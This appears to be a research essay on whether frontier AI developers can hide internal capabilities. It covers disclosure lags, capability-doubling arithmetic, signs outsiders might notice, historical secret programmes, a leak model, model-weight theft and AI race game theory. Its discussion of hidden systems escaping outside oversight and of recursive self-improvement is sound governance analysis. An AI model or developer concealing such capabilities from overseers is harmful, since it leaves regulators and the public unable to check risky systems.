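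The case with the clearest dates is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a new model widely. Staff got an early version on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on April 7. Because the company had seen signs of the model's strength before February 24, at least some of its abilities went undisclosed for more than six weeks.

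An outsider would not have learned about Anthropic's best system from its regular reports during those weeks, even though the company publishes more about its internal models than the law requires. Its February 2026 risk report covered no model more capable than Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's mathematical results show that a developer can disclose an ability without releasing the model behind it. On September 8, 2026, five days after Astra's launch, the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an internal system. Four weeks later, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released many more results from an internal frontier model and said it was still working to release the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths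 release*, puts the number of papers at 722.

By September 8 the public knew that OpenAI had a system able to solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, and a month later nobody outside the company could use it still. We don't know when the system first became able to do this. We also don't know what else it could do, since a proof in fluid dynamics reveals little about its skill at AI research or hacking.

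OpenAI was quicker to disclose that Astra had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. It warned of this in advance and confirmed it in *Path to Astra* two days before the launch. It was brief about internal use. According to the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section "Internal Deployment of Astra" takes up less than one of the document's more than seventy pages.

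There seems to be no systematic estimate of the disclosure lag. The dated cases run from six weeks to six months, which overlaps with Kokotajlo's three to nine months but is somewhat shorter. This may be because outsiders can date only the start of internal use, or because his guess was too high. The cases also include only models that their developers eventually announced, so they would miss a system that a company has hidden for a year and is still hiding.

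### How much a few months can hide

The same lag in months leaves a larger capability gap when progress is faster. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months and outsiders' knowledge is *L* months out of date, the developer's best system is ahead of the best one they know about by a factor of 2^(L/d). A six-month lag means a factor of four if capability doubles every three months, and a factor of 64 if it doubles every month.

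*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one such doubling time. The benchmark tests "experimental research taste", meaning how well a model chooses experiments and draws conclusions from the results. The model under test describes each experiment to a fixed coding model, which writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports back. This continues for up to 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research problems and recruited 24 human experts to attempt them under the same conditions, with at least two experts on each. They compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

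They score each model by its compute multiplier. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a result and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Between 2023 and December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every three months, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

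The same benchmark gives a much slower rate if we look only at the quality of a model's final result and ignore how much computing it used. By that measure, the leading models' scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The table shows how much progress different lags would hide at each rate, and at a hypothetical doubling time of one month.

| Disclosure lag | Doubling every 14.6 months (quality of final result) | Doubling every 3 months (compute multiplier) | Doubling every month (hypothetical) |
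|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks, as with Mythos Preview | 1.07 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 3 months | 1.15 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.3 | 4 | 64 |
| 9 months | 1.5 | 8 | 512 |

At today's measured rates, a six-month lag might hide a model that needs a quarter of the computing time to find a given result but whose final results are only about a third better. The fourfold reduction in computing time could be anywhere from 2.3-fold to about 12-fold if we use the ends of the interval for the doubling time.

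Neither rate measures general capability. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that are easy to score and give quick feedback, but much real research is hard to score and gives slow feedback. They also plotted the models by release date, so their trend describes what the public could use. The trend inside the companies could be faster or slower.

The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant during the lag, which won't be true if a hidden model speeds up its developer's research. Suppose capability doubles every three months for the first half of a six-month lag and every month for the second half. That makes four doublings instead of two, so the same six-month lag hides a factor of 16 rather than 4. Outsiders used to six-month lags couldn't notice the difference until the next announcement, when progress that had been smooth inside the company would look like a sudden jump.

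People disagree about whether research will speed up like this. Jaffe and Sherburn fed their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that the probability of runaway progress from better research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive substitution, and the result holds only if the trend continues and the benchmark reflects real frontier research. A sceptic would say that returns to intelligence often diminish, and that even well-chosen experiments take time and chips.

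### Signs that outsiders might notice

A developer with a hidden system that does valuable research would probably change its behavior in some ways, but each change would also have ordinary explanations.

Unexpectedly good research is the clearest sign of an unusually capable system. Anyone who read the Navier–Stokes proof could tell that OpenAI's best system was out of the ordinary. OpenAI also disclosed that the average result in its October release took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service, so outsiders knew the system could produce many such results cheaply. But OpenAI published all this because it wanted the credit. A developer that wanted to hide its system would withhold its results, and would have the most reason to withhold those most useful for AI research.

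Outsiders might also notice a developer moving chips from serving customers to research. If they could estimate the developer's total compute and subtract what its public products need, a large remainder would suggest heavy internal use. The total is fairly easy to estimate from satellite images and company filings. The products' share is harder to estimate because it depends on how many requests customers make and how much compute each takes, and companies don't usually publish either. From outside, a data centre that serves a chatbot looks the same as one that runs thousands of AI systems doing research. Customers might see tighter usage limits or higher prices, but growing demand could also cause these. Even if the developer had moved chips to research, it might only need them for an ordinary training run.

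Hiring is a weaker sign. A company whose AI does most of the research needs fewer junior researchers, so it might stop recruiting them. But a company might also stop because it is short of money or thinks a smaller team works better. A company hiding its AI could also avoid attention by moving people to other projects instead of dismissing them.

Faster or better releases might mean that a developer has a hidden system helping to build them. Google DeepMind's statements in late 2026 show how hard this is to judge, even when a company discusses it openly. In October, as Decrypt reported, the company said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment by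 the organisation. But in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Perhaps things changed within a few weeks. Perhaps AI was a "major factor" in recent gains without producing a "significant speed-up", because its help only made up for problems that were getting harder. Or the October statement may have been based on measurements, while the November one was closer to salesmanship. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right, and they imply very different rates of improvement in the company's internal systems.

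Insiders can find the question hard as well. Mythos Preview's gains were above Anthropic's previous trend, and Anthropic concluded that something other than AI speeding up its research had caused them, but it held this conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. If a company with full access to its own records is unsure, a rival or regulator that sees only release dates is unlikely to be able to tell. Several signs at once, such as fewer public chips, less hiring and faster releases, would justify asking the company questions but would not be proof.

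### How long could a hidden lead last?

A lead stops being secret when the developer announces it, someone leaks it, or another group openly builds something equally good. How quickly others catch up therefore roughly limits how long the world could remain unaware that such a capability is possible, even if the leader announces nothing.

The easiest followers to measure are developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. The average gap in score was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

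Such figures depend on how the gap is measured, because scores jump with each new release. Suppose the best closed model scores 60 in January, a new closed model scores 70 in May, and an open model scores 65 in July. The open model is six months behind if we count from the January model, but two months behind if we count from the May model. A straight line between the two closed models reaches 65 in March, which makes the gap four months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends fitting smooth curves for this reason. *How far behind are open models?* instead compares when the first closed and the first open model passed each of a series of score thresholds. That method leaves out thresholds no open model has reached yet, so it probably understates the gap a little.

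All these methods compare released models, so any hidden lead must be added to their estimates. Suppose a developer finishes a system that is three months ahead of anything on sale. If the usual pace continues, other companies will sell something as good in about three months, and anyone will be able to download an equivalent about four months later, or about seven months after the system was finished. For a system nine months ahead, the top of Kokotajlo's range, the total is about 13 months.

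The real time could be shorter, because rival companies may have hidden systems of their own. If every frontier developer's internal systems are six months ahead of its public products, none has much of a lead over the others. The time could also be longer, because followers learn partly by distilling the models that leaders release. A leader that stops releasing its best systems therefore slows the groups that would otherwise expose it.

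The leader would also keep advancing while followers caught up with its old position. In the seven-month example, a leader working at the usual speed would have made seven more months of progress by the time open-weight developers matched its hidden system, so its lead would be unchanged. If the hidden system had doubled the speed of the leader's research, the leader would have made 14 months of progress. At TasteVal's three-month doubling time, it would then be 25 times ahead of the followers instead of 5 times. The followers might think they had caught up, because they had just matched the system the leader finished seven months earlier.

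## How secret programmes have come to light

Governments have hidden several very large programmes, and historians now know a good deal about how the secrets came out. These cases can help us work out who tends to learn of a secret first, but we can't use them to count secret programmes, because they exclude any that never came out. The durations in the table run from roughly when work began, and some starting dates could be off by a year or so.

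| Programme | Size | Time hidden from the public | Time hidden from a foreign rival | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States | About 130,000 workers at its peak | 3 years | None | President Truman's announcement after Hiroshima |
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | About 30,000 staff | About 18 years | About 15 years | Defectors, then an admission by President Yeltsin |
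| Natanz, Iran | A plant for about 50,000 centrifuges | About 2 years | Probably less than 2 years | An exiled opposition group |
| Fordow, Iran | A plant for about 3,000 centrifuges | About 3 years | Less than 3 years | The United States, Britain and France |
| Al Kibar, Syria | One nuclear reactor | About 7 years | About 6 years | An Israeli air strike, then an American briefing |
| Public-key cryptography, Britain | Three people | 27 years | Unknown | The agency's own disclosure |

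In all the weapons cases, a foreign government seems to have known before the public did.

### The Manhattan Project

A project can be enormous without the public learning what it is for. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the American bomb programme's plant, payroll and labour force to those of the country's car industry. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, only seven or eight members of Congress knew about an $800 million appropriation for the bomb. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* describes how congressional leaders buried such sums in larger spending bills. The Secretary of War also persuaded Senator Harry Truman to drop an inquiry. Even after becoming vice president, Truman didn't learn what the project was until President Roosevelt died in April 1945.

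But information leaked often. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites the project's official history, which records over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. That is roughly one leak for every 87 people employed on the project at its peak. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In one case, Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

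The historian Alex Wellerstein considers a March 1944 article in the *Cleveland Press* the worst leak of the Manhattan Project (*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, 2013). A columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico described a guarded town called Los Alamos, named J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge and passed on reports of huge explosions. But the article also offered several theories about the town's purpose, including chemical weapons and a beam that stopped aircraft engines. Censors then blocked a follow-up in *Time*. *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes the Army's atomic weapon as an "open secret" among Washington politicians and journalists shortly before its use. Much of the public's ignorance arose because editors cooperated with the censors and readers had no way to put the pieces together.

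Soviet sources reported the British and American atomic bomb efforts shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*. The US Army took over the American work only in the following year. Later, spies inside the project, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on technical details. The full extent of the spying took much longer to come out. Russia's foreign intelligence service released a large set of the wartime documents in 1992, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998).

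A Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, also guessed the secret without help from spies. Wellerstein notes that American physicists began to censor themselves after the discovery of nuclear fission. Flyorov had helped to discover a form of fission in 1940 and knew how active the field had been. When he found that papers on it had stopped appearing, he concluded that the people who used to write them were working on a bomb. In 1942 he wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov and then to Stalin, though the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. The letter probably mattered less than this story suggests, since a Wilson Center summary credits both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports with prompting Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

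The same secrecy worked much better against Germany. German physicists interned in England seem to have been genuinely surprised by the news of Hiroshima. In the discussion below his essay, Wellerstein argues that it wasn't very hard to discover the programme "once you thought to ask the question", and mentions a group of Indian physicists who also worked it out. If he is right, secrecy protects a programme of this size mainly from people who aren't looking for it.

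### Weapons programmes in peacetime

Biopreparat is the main exception to the rule that determined rivals find out quickly. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat to develop such weapons under the cover of a civilian organisation for vaccines and medicines. American officials were suspicious, especially after anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979. But the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed this. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

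Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's buildings throughout this period, but the images were little help because a plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines, and Soviet scientists could not easily leave the country or talk to foreigners.

Outsiders found Iran's nuclear sites faster. Iran had been building its underground uranium enrichment plant at Natanz for about two years when an exiled opposition group described it at a press conference in August 2002. Iran told international inspectors about Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain, in September 2009, apparently because it had learned that Western intelligence agencies already knew about it. A few days later the American, British and French leaders announced it publicly, and American officials said they had been watching the site for years.

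In Syria, American analysts had seen a large, plain building at Al Kibar in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. Israel identified it as a nuclear reactor in 2007 from photographs of its interior, which Israeli agents had reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer, and bombed it that September. The US government did not publicly confirm this identification until April 2008.

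The public sometimes stays ignorant of a secret programme because governments that know about it have their own reasons to keep it secret. An intelligence agency that discovered a hidden AI project might likewise prefer to watch it, steal from it or sabotage it, and would probably lose some of these options by revealing the project.

International inspectors did worse than the intelligence agencies. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that an inspection system designed to monitor declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite inspections. Inspectors now look for secret sites using tips from national agencies as well as their own information. Baker reports that every known programme the old system missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. This is less reassuring for AI,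 because a state needs years to get from an enrichment plant to a bomb, while a developer can use a new model as soon as it finishes training.

### A secret kept by three people

Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ disclosed their work in December 1997. The work had required no factory, hardly any money and very few people, so there was no site to photograph and almost nobody who could leak it.

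GCHQ's methods stayed secret for only a few years, although the case looks like the best historical support for the idea that a small team could hide an AI breakthrough for decades. Academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978, as Bostrom noted, so Williamson's method stayed secret for about two years and Cocks's for four or five. GCHQ's 27 years of secrecy mainly hid the fact that its staff had been first. Even a team that never leaks can't stop another team from having the same idea. Many more people work on AI today than worked on cryptography outside government in the 1970s, so others might rediscover a secret algorithm even sooner.

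### A model of leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (*PLoS ONE*, 2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes models how group size affects secrecy. He assumes that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance *p* of exposing it each year, whether deliberately or by accident, and that a single leak ends the secret. If *N* people keep it for *t* years, the expected number of leaks is *pNt*, and the chance of at least one is about 1 − exp(−*pNt*).

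To estimate *p*, Grimes used three American scandals and assumed that each had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did:

- PRISM, the surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden exposed, with 30,000 people over 6 years. This gives *p* = 4.09×10⁻⁶.
- The Tuskegee experiment, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, with 6,700 people over 25 years. This gives *p* = 4.20×10⁻⁶.
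- Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory, with 500 people over 6 years. This gives *p* = 2.45×10⁻⁴.

The highest rate is 60 times the lowest. This matters a great deal for a secret that lasts two years:

| People who know | Chance of exposure at the lowest rate | Chance of exposure at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08% | 4.8% |
| 5,000 | 4.0% | 91% |

Grimes's own equation gives 76% instead of 91% in the last cell, and about the same figures in the others. It uses the probability of at least one leak in a year, which cannot be more than 1, where the simpler formula uses the expected number of leaks per year. Because of that limit, even a secret known to everyone on Earth would have a 37% chance of surviving its first year, so the simpler formula seems better for large groups.

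The paper also had a calculus error in its treatment of groups that shrink as members die, one of the complaints in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017). *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the error, which doesn't affect groups of constant size like the ones here.

The estimates of *p* are a much bigger problem, because all three come from secrets that got out. If most secrets of this kind never get out, the true rate is lower, and nobody can count the secrets that are still being kept. Grimes accepts that this might bias the estimates upwards, but thinks his generous guesses about group size more than make up for it.

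Those guesses are very generous. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the NSA's entire staff, and Robbins points out that the number who knew might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, Grimes's method gives a rate of about 4.1×10⁻⁴, which is 100 times as high. The chance that a secret among 100 people comes out within two years then rises from 0.08% to about 8%. The two biases have opposite effects on the estimate, and we don't know which is larger.

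People also differ in what they know and in why they might talk. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that the number of people in a position to discover a secret has little to do with the size of the institution. The Tuskegee doctors published their results in medical journals for anyone to read, while Snowden had to plan carefully and take enormous personal risks. Hagen also reports an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that the people who exposed the three scandals worked nearby, found out and objected, and were not conspirators themselves. On this view, *N* should count everyone who might stumble on the secret, and a few people with good access and a strong motive might account for most of the risk of exposure.

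The Manhattan Project is a useful test of Grimes's leak rates because he did not use it to estimate them. For 130,000 people over three years, the lowest rate gives an 80% chance of exposure and the highest makes exposure practically certain. Yet the American public didn't find out. Luck may explain this, and Wellerstein thinks it does in part. But most of the workers didn't know what they were making. If 5,000 people knew, the lowest rate gives only a 6% chance of exposure.

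The project also stayed secret despite more than 1,500 leaks, although under the model a single leak would have exposed it. A leak ends a secret only if someone understands it, believes it and repeats it to people who matter. The model is therefore poor at estimating the probability of exposure, but it is more useful for comparisons. When the probability is small, halving either the number of people or the time roughly halves it, whatever the value of *p*.

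### Would an AI project leak in the same way?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state likely could not race to build superintelligence in secret "given the scale required". History mostly supports this if "secret" means hidden from a rival's intelligence service, though Biopreparat is a cautionary exception. If it means hidden from the public, the Manhattan Project is a clear counterexample, although a world war and a cooperative press helped keep it secret.

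AI developers have fewer of these advantages. The Manhattan Project's official history, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, says that people kept quiet largely out of "patriotism, loyalty to the fighting men" and a wish to surprise the enemy. Staff at an AI company might feel no such duty, and some might think the secrecy itself is wrong. They also change jobs, often to direct competitors, which physicists at Los Alamos could not do.

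Accidents can also still expose secret programmes. In March 2026, while Mythos Preview was still internal, *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of the model in a publicly searchable store of web files. The public learned that the model existed without an insider deliberately leaking it.

Several documented cases since 2024 involve people taking information from AI developers, or allegedly doing so:

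- In July 2024, the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI had told its employees but not the public or the FBI. So the theft itself stayed hidden from the public for more than a year.
- In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account, starting in May 2022, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Google caught Ding only in late 2023.
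- In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had taken confidential information about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI.
- In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models by asking them millions of questions. Distillation of this kind reaches only what customers can use, so it would not reveal a hidden system.

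None of these cases is known to have involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. But this list, like Grimes's sample, includes only the thefts that somebody noticed. The Google and OpenAI cases suggest that a competent foreign intelligence service could have been inside a developer for a year or more without the public knowing.

Someone who stole an AI model might also gain more than the Soviet spies did. Even with detailed information about the bomb, the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build an industry to process it, and Wellerstein leans towards thinking that it would have had a bomb at about the same time without spying. A thief could copy a model's weights from another continent and use them almost at once. Foreign intelligence services therefore have a stronger motive to break into an AI developer than the Soviet Union had to penetrate Los Alamos, and they may not need to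 recruit an insider.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games in which participants played governments and AI companies. Theft of model weights or secret algorithms was among the most common events. The games are evidence of what players think of doing, but not of how often spies would succeed.

Flyorov's method would probably work less well today. He could learn from the silence of the journals because physicists had been publishing freely until shortly before. Frontier developers already keep many of their best methods secret, so outsiders would find it hard to notice if they hid one more. A sudden silence might still be informative where a developer has been publishing a lot. If OpenAI stopped releasing mathematical results, for example, mathematicians would notice within months, but they could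 not tell whether the company had something to hide or had moved its staff and chips to other work.

The largest difference from the historical cases may be the much smaller research staff that Kokotajlo expects. If AI let a developer cut the number of people who know about its best system from 5,000 to 100, the chance of a leak within two years would fall from 4% to 0.08% at Grimes's lowest rate. The chance would probably fall by less than this, because the remaining 100 would be the people with the best access, and a foreign intelligence service could concentrate on recruiting one of them.

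Replacing staff with AI would do little to stop a hacker. A developer that ran thousands of AI systems as researchers would have to keep the model's weights on networked machines, and an intruder who reached those machines could copy the weights without speaking to anyone. So having fewer staff would probably do more to hide a system from the public than from a foreign intelligence service.

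## Does knowing a rival's position make a race more dangerous?

Spies, departing staff and a developer's own announcements give its rivals some idea of its progress. A rival that learns it is slightly behind may cut corners on safety to catch up, while one that learns it is too far behind to catch up may see no point in rushing. Researchers have built mathematical models to work out which effect is larger. In the best-known model, surprisingly, everybody is safer when the racers know less.

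### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The losing teams do no harm. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*, so a winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

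In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The model doesn't cover stronger hatred, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes an example from the Cold War, "Better dead than Red".

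Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Since safety runs only from 0 to 1, μ determines how much capability matters compared with taking fewer precautions. If μ is 10, most differences in capability are larger than anything a team could gain by dropping its precautions. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can beat the strongest by taking slightly more risk.

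Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They solve the model under three information conditions. For *n* teams, the safety levels are as follows, except that safety never goes above 1:

| What the teams know | Safety in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | μ/(*en*) for every team |
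| Each team knows only its own capability, *c* | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) |
| All capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by Δ | Δ/*e* for the leader |

When no team knows any team's capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But its own AI also becomes more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* is μ/(*en*).

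When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway. With two teams and full enmity, a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/2. If its rival follows the same rule, the team's chance of winning at safety level *s* is proportional to its own score, *c* − *s*. Its chance of winning safely is then proportional to *s*(*c* − *s*), which is largest when *s* is half of *c*.

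When all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which makes winning worth roughly *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two values are equal when *s* is Δ/*e*. At that point the runner-up stops trying to overtake, so the leader has no reason to take more risk.

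### A small lead and a large one

Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1 and μ is 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5. Team B's is either 1.4, which gives A a small lead, or 0.5, which gives A a large one. A wins in every case, and the table shows the chance that its AI causes a disaster. The last column averages over all possible pairs of capabilities.

| What the teams know | Small lead (0.1) | Large lead (1.0) | Average over all pairs |
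|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Each knows only its own | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| All capabilities are public | 90% | 0% | 42% |

The 90% comes from a race to the bottom. If A took every precaution, its score would be 0.5, and B could beat it with a safety level just under 0.9. A would then have to lower its own safety a little, and B would respond, until B had no safety left to give up and A's was down to 0.1. With the large lead, A can be completely safe because B could not win even by dropping all its precautions.

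Public information therefore makes the race much more dangerous when the teams are close and safer when they are far apart. It increases the danger on average here because three-quarters of all pairs are less than 1 apart, and in each of those the leader takes some risk.

The difference grows as μ, the importance of skill, increases. When teams know only their own capability, a dangerous winner must be weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. The chance of this shrinks in proportion to 1/μ². When capabilities are public, danger requires only that the two teams are close in capability, and the chance of that shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ. For two teams and a μ of at least 1 + *e*, the average risk is (1 + *e*)²/(3μ²) with private information and *e*(3μ − *e*)/(3μ²) with public information.

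The paper's formulas give the following risks for other settings:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Even in this model, more information does not always increase the risk. In the third row, where enmity is moderate and skill matters little, making capabilities public is safer than leaving each team to guess about the other. In the last row, going from two teams to five raises the risk a great deal, and knowing rivals' capabilities as well as its own then makes little difference.

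The safest condition, in which no developer knows any capability, even its own, may also no longer be achievable. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this condition, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Frontier developers still don't know exactly what general AI requires, but they have a much better idea of how good their own systems are. The practical choice is therefore mostly between private and public information.

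### When winning is partly luck

The finding that public information is so dangerous depends on the model's assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. When two teams are level, a minute cut in safety therefore makes a team's chance of winning jump from even to certain. With public information, both teams know exactly where that jump is. A team that knows only its own capability can't tell whether a small cut would make the difference, so it expects to gain much less from one.

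In most real races, a small lead does not secure the whole reward, because research is unpredictable and a company that comes second can often still make plenty of money. If a small cut in safety only slightly improves a team's chance of a slightly larger reward, knowing that a rival is close gives the team much less reason to make that cut.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the jump with a gradual slope. In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each state again has a score, *k*, equal to its capability minus its safety, but the one with the higher score is only more likely to win. State 1 wins with probability

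exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss whatever the states do. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10 and 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

In this version of the model, two states that know they are exactly level each choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), or 1 if that is smaller. In the original model, they would give up all their safety and a disaster would be certain. Here, with an enmity of 0.9, the risk is 78% if *m* is 10, 56% if *m* is 5 and zero if *m* is 2. So close rivals are dangerous only if cutting safety greatly improves their chance of winning.

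Openness can therefore reveal a wide gap in capability, which leads both sides to take less risk, or a narrow one, which leads them to take more. In the paper's main simulation, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. This threshold is high, because at an *m* of 6 a state that abandoned all its precautions would beat an equally capable, fully careful rival 99.8% of the time.

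Private information stays dangerous in less decisive races because a weak state never learns that it is too far behind to win, so it keeps taking risks in the hope that its rival is weak too. Even in very decisive races, openness may add little danger. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which describe the limiting case of a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of 49% for both private and public information at this simulation's settings.

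In both models, enmity also includes the size of the prize. Losing to a rival is worse if the states hate each other, but also if the technology would give the winner a lot of power. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states would be unlikely to cut many corners over a slightly better fighter jet, even against a bitter enemy. For two level states in a race with an *m* of 5, the risk is 56% at an enmity of 0.9 but zero at 0.4. With a smaller prize, openness is also safer over a wider range of μ. By Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams, public information is the more dangerous condition when μ is above 1 at full enmity, above about 1.7 at an enmity of 0.5, and above about 2.5 at an enmity of 0.2.

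### If losers can cause disasters too

Both versions so far assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. This seems wrong for frontier AI, where a company in third place may well have a system powerful enough to do serious harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also try a version in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's.

If the loser's safety counts as well as the winner's, the race becomes more dangerous under all three information conditions. A state that takes care loses as much speed as before but now gets only part of the benefit, much as a country that cuts its carbon emissions does. If the winner's and loser's safety count equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about any capability choose a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner's safety counts, unless they were already at the maximum. The loser is also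 likely to be the less capable state, which tends to be the less careful one. Weak states do have a new reason to be careful, since their safety matters even if they lose, but this effect is smaller than the first two.

### Is the AI race a decisive one?

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early on, when success requires searching through many ideas, and higher when a technology improves on an existing one. They use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is better early in a race and secrecy is better near the end. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025)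 reaches a similar result with a different kind of model. In that model, verifying AI research slows the race during development but makes it less stable just before the end.

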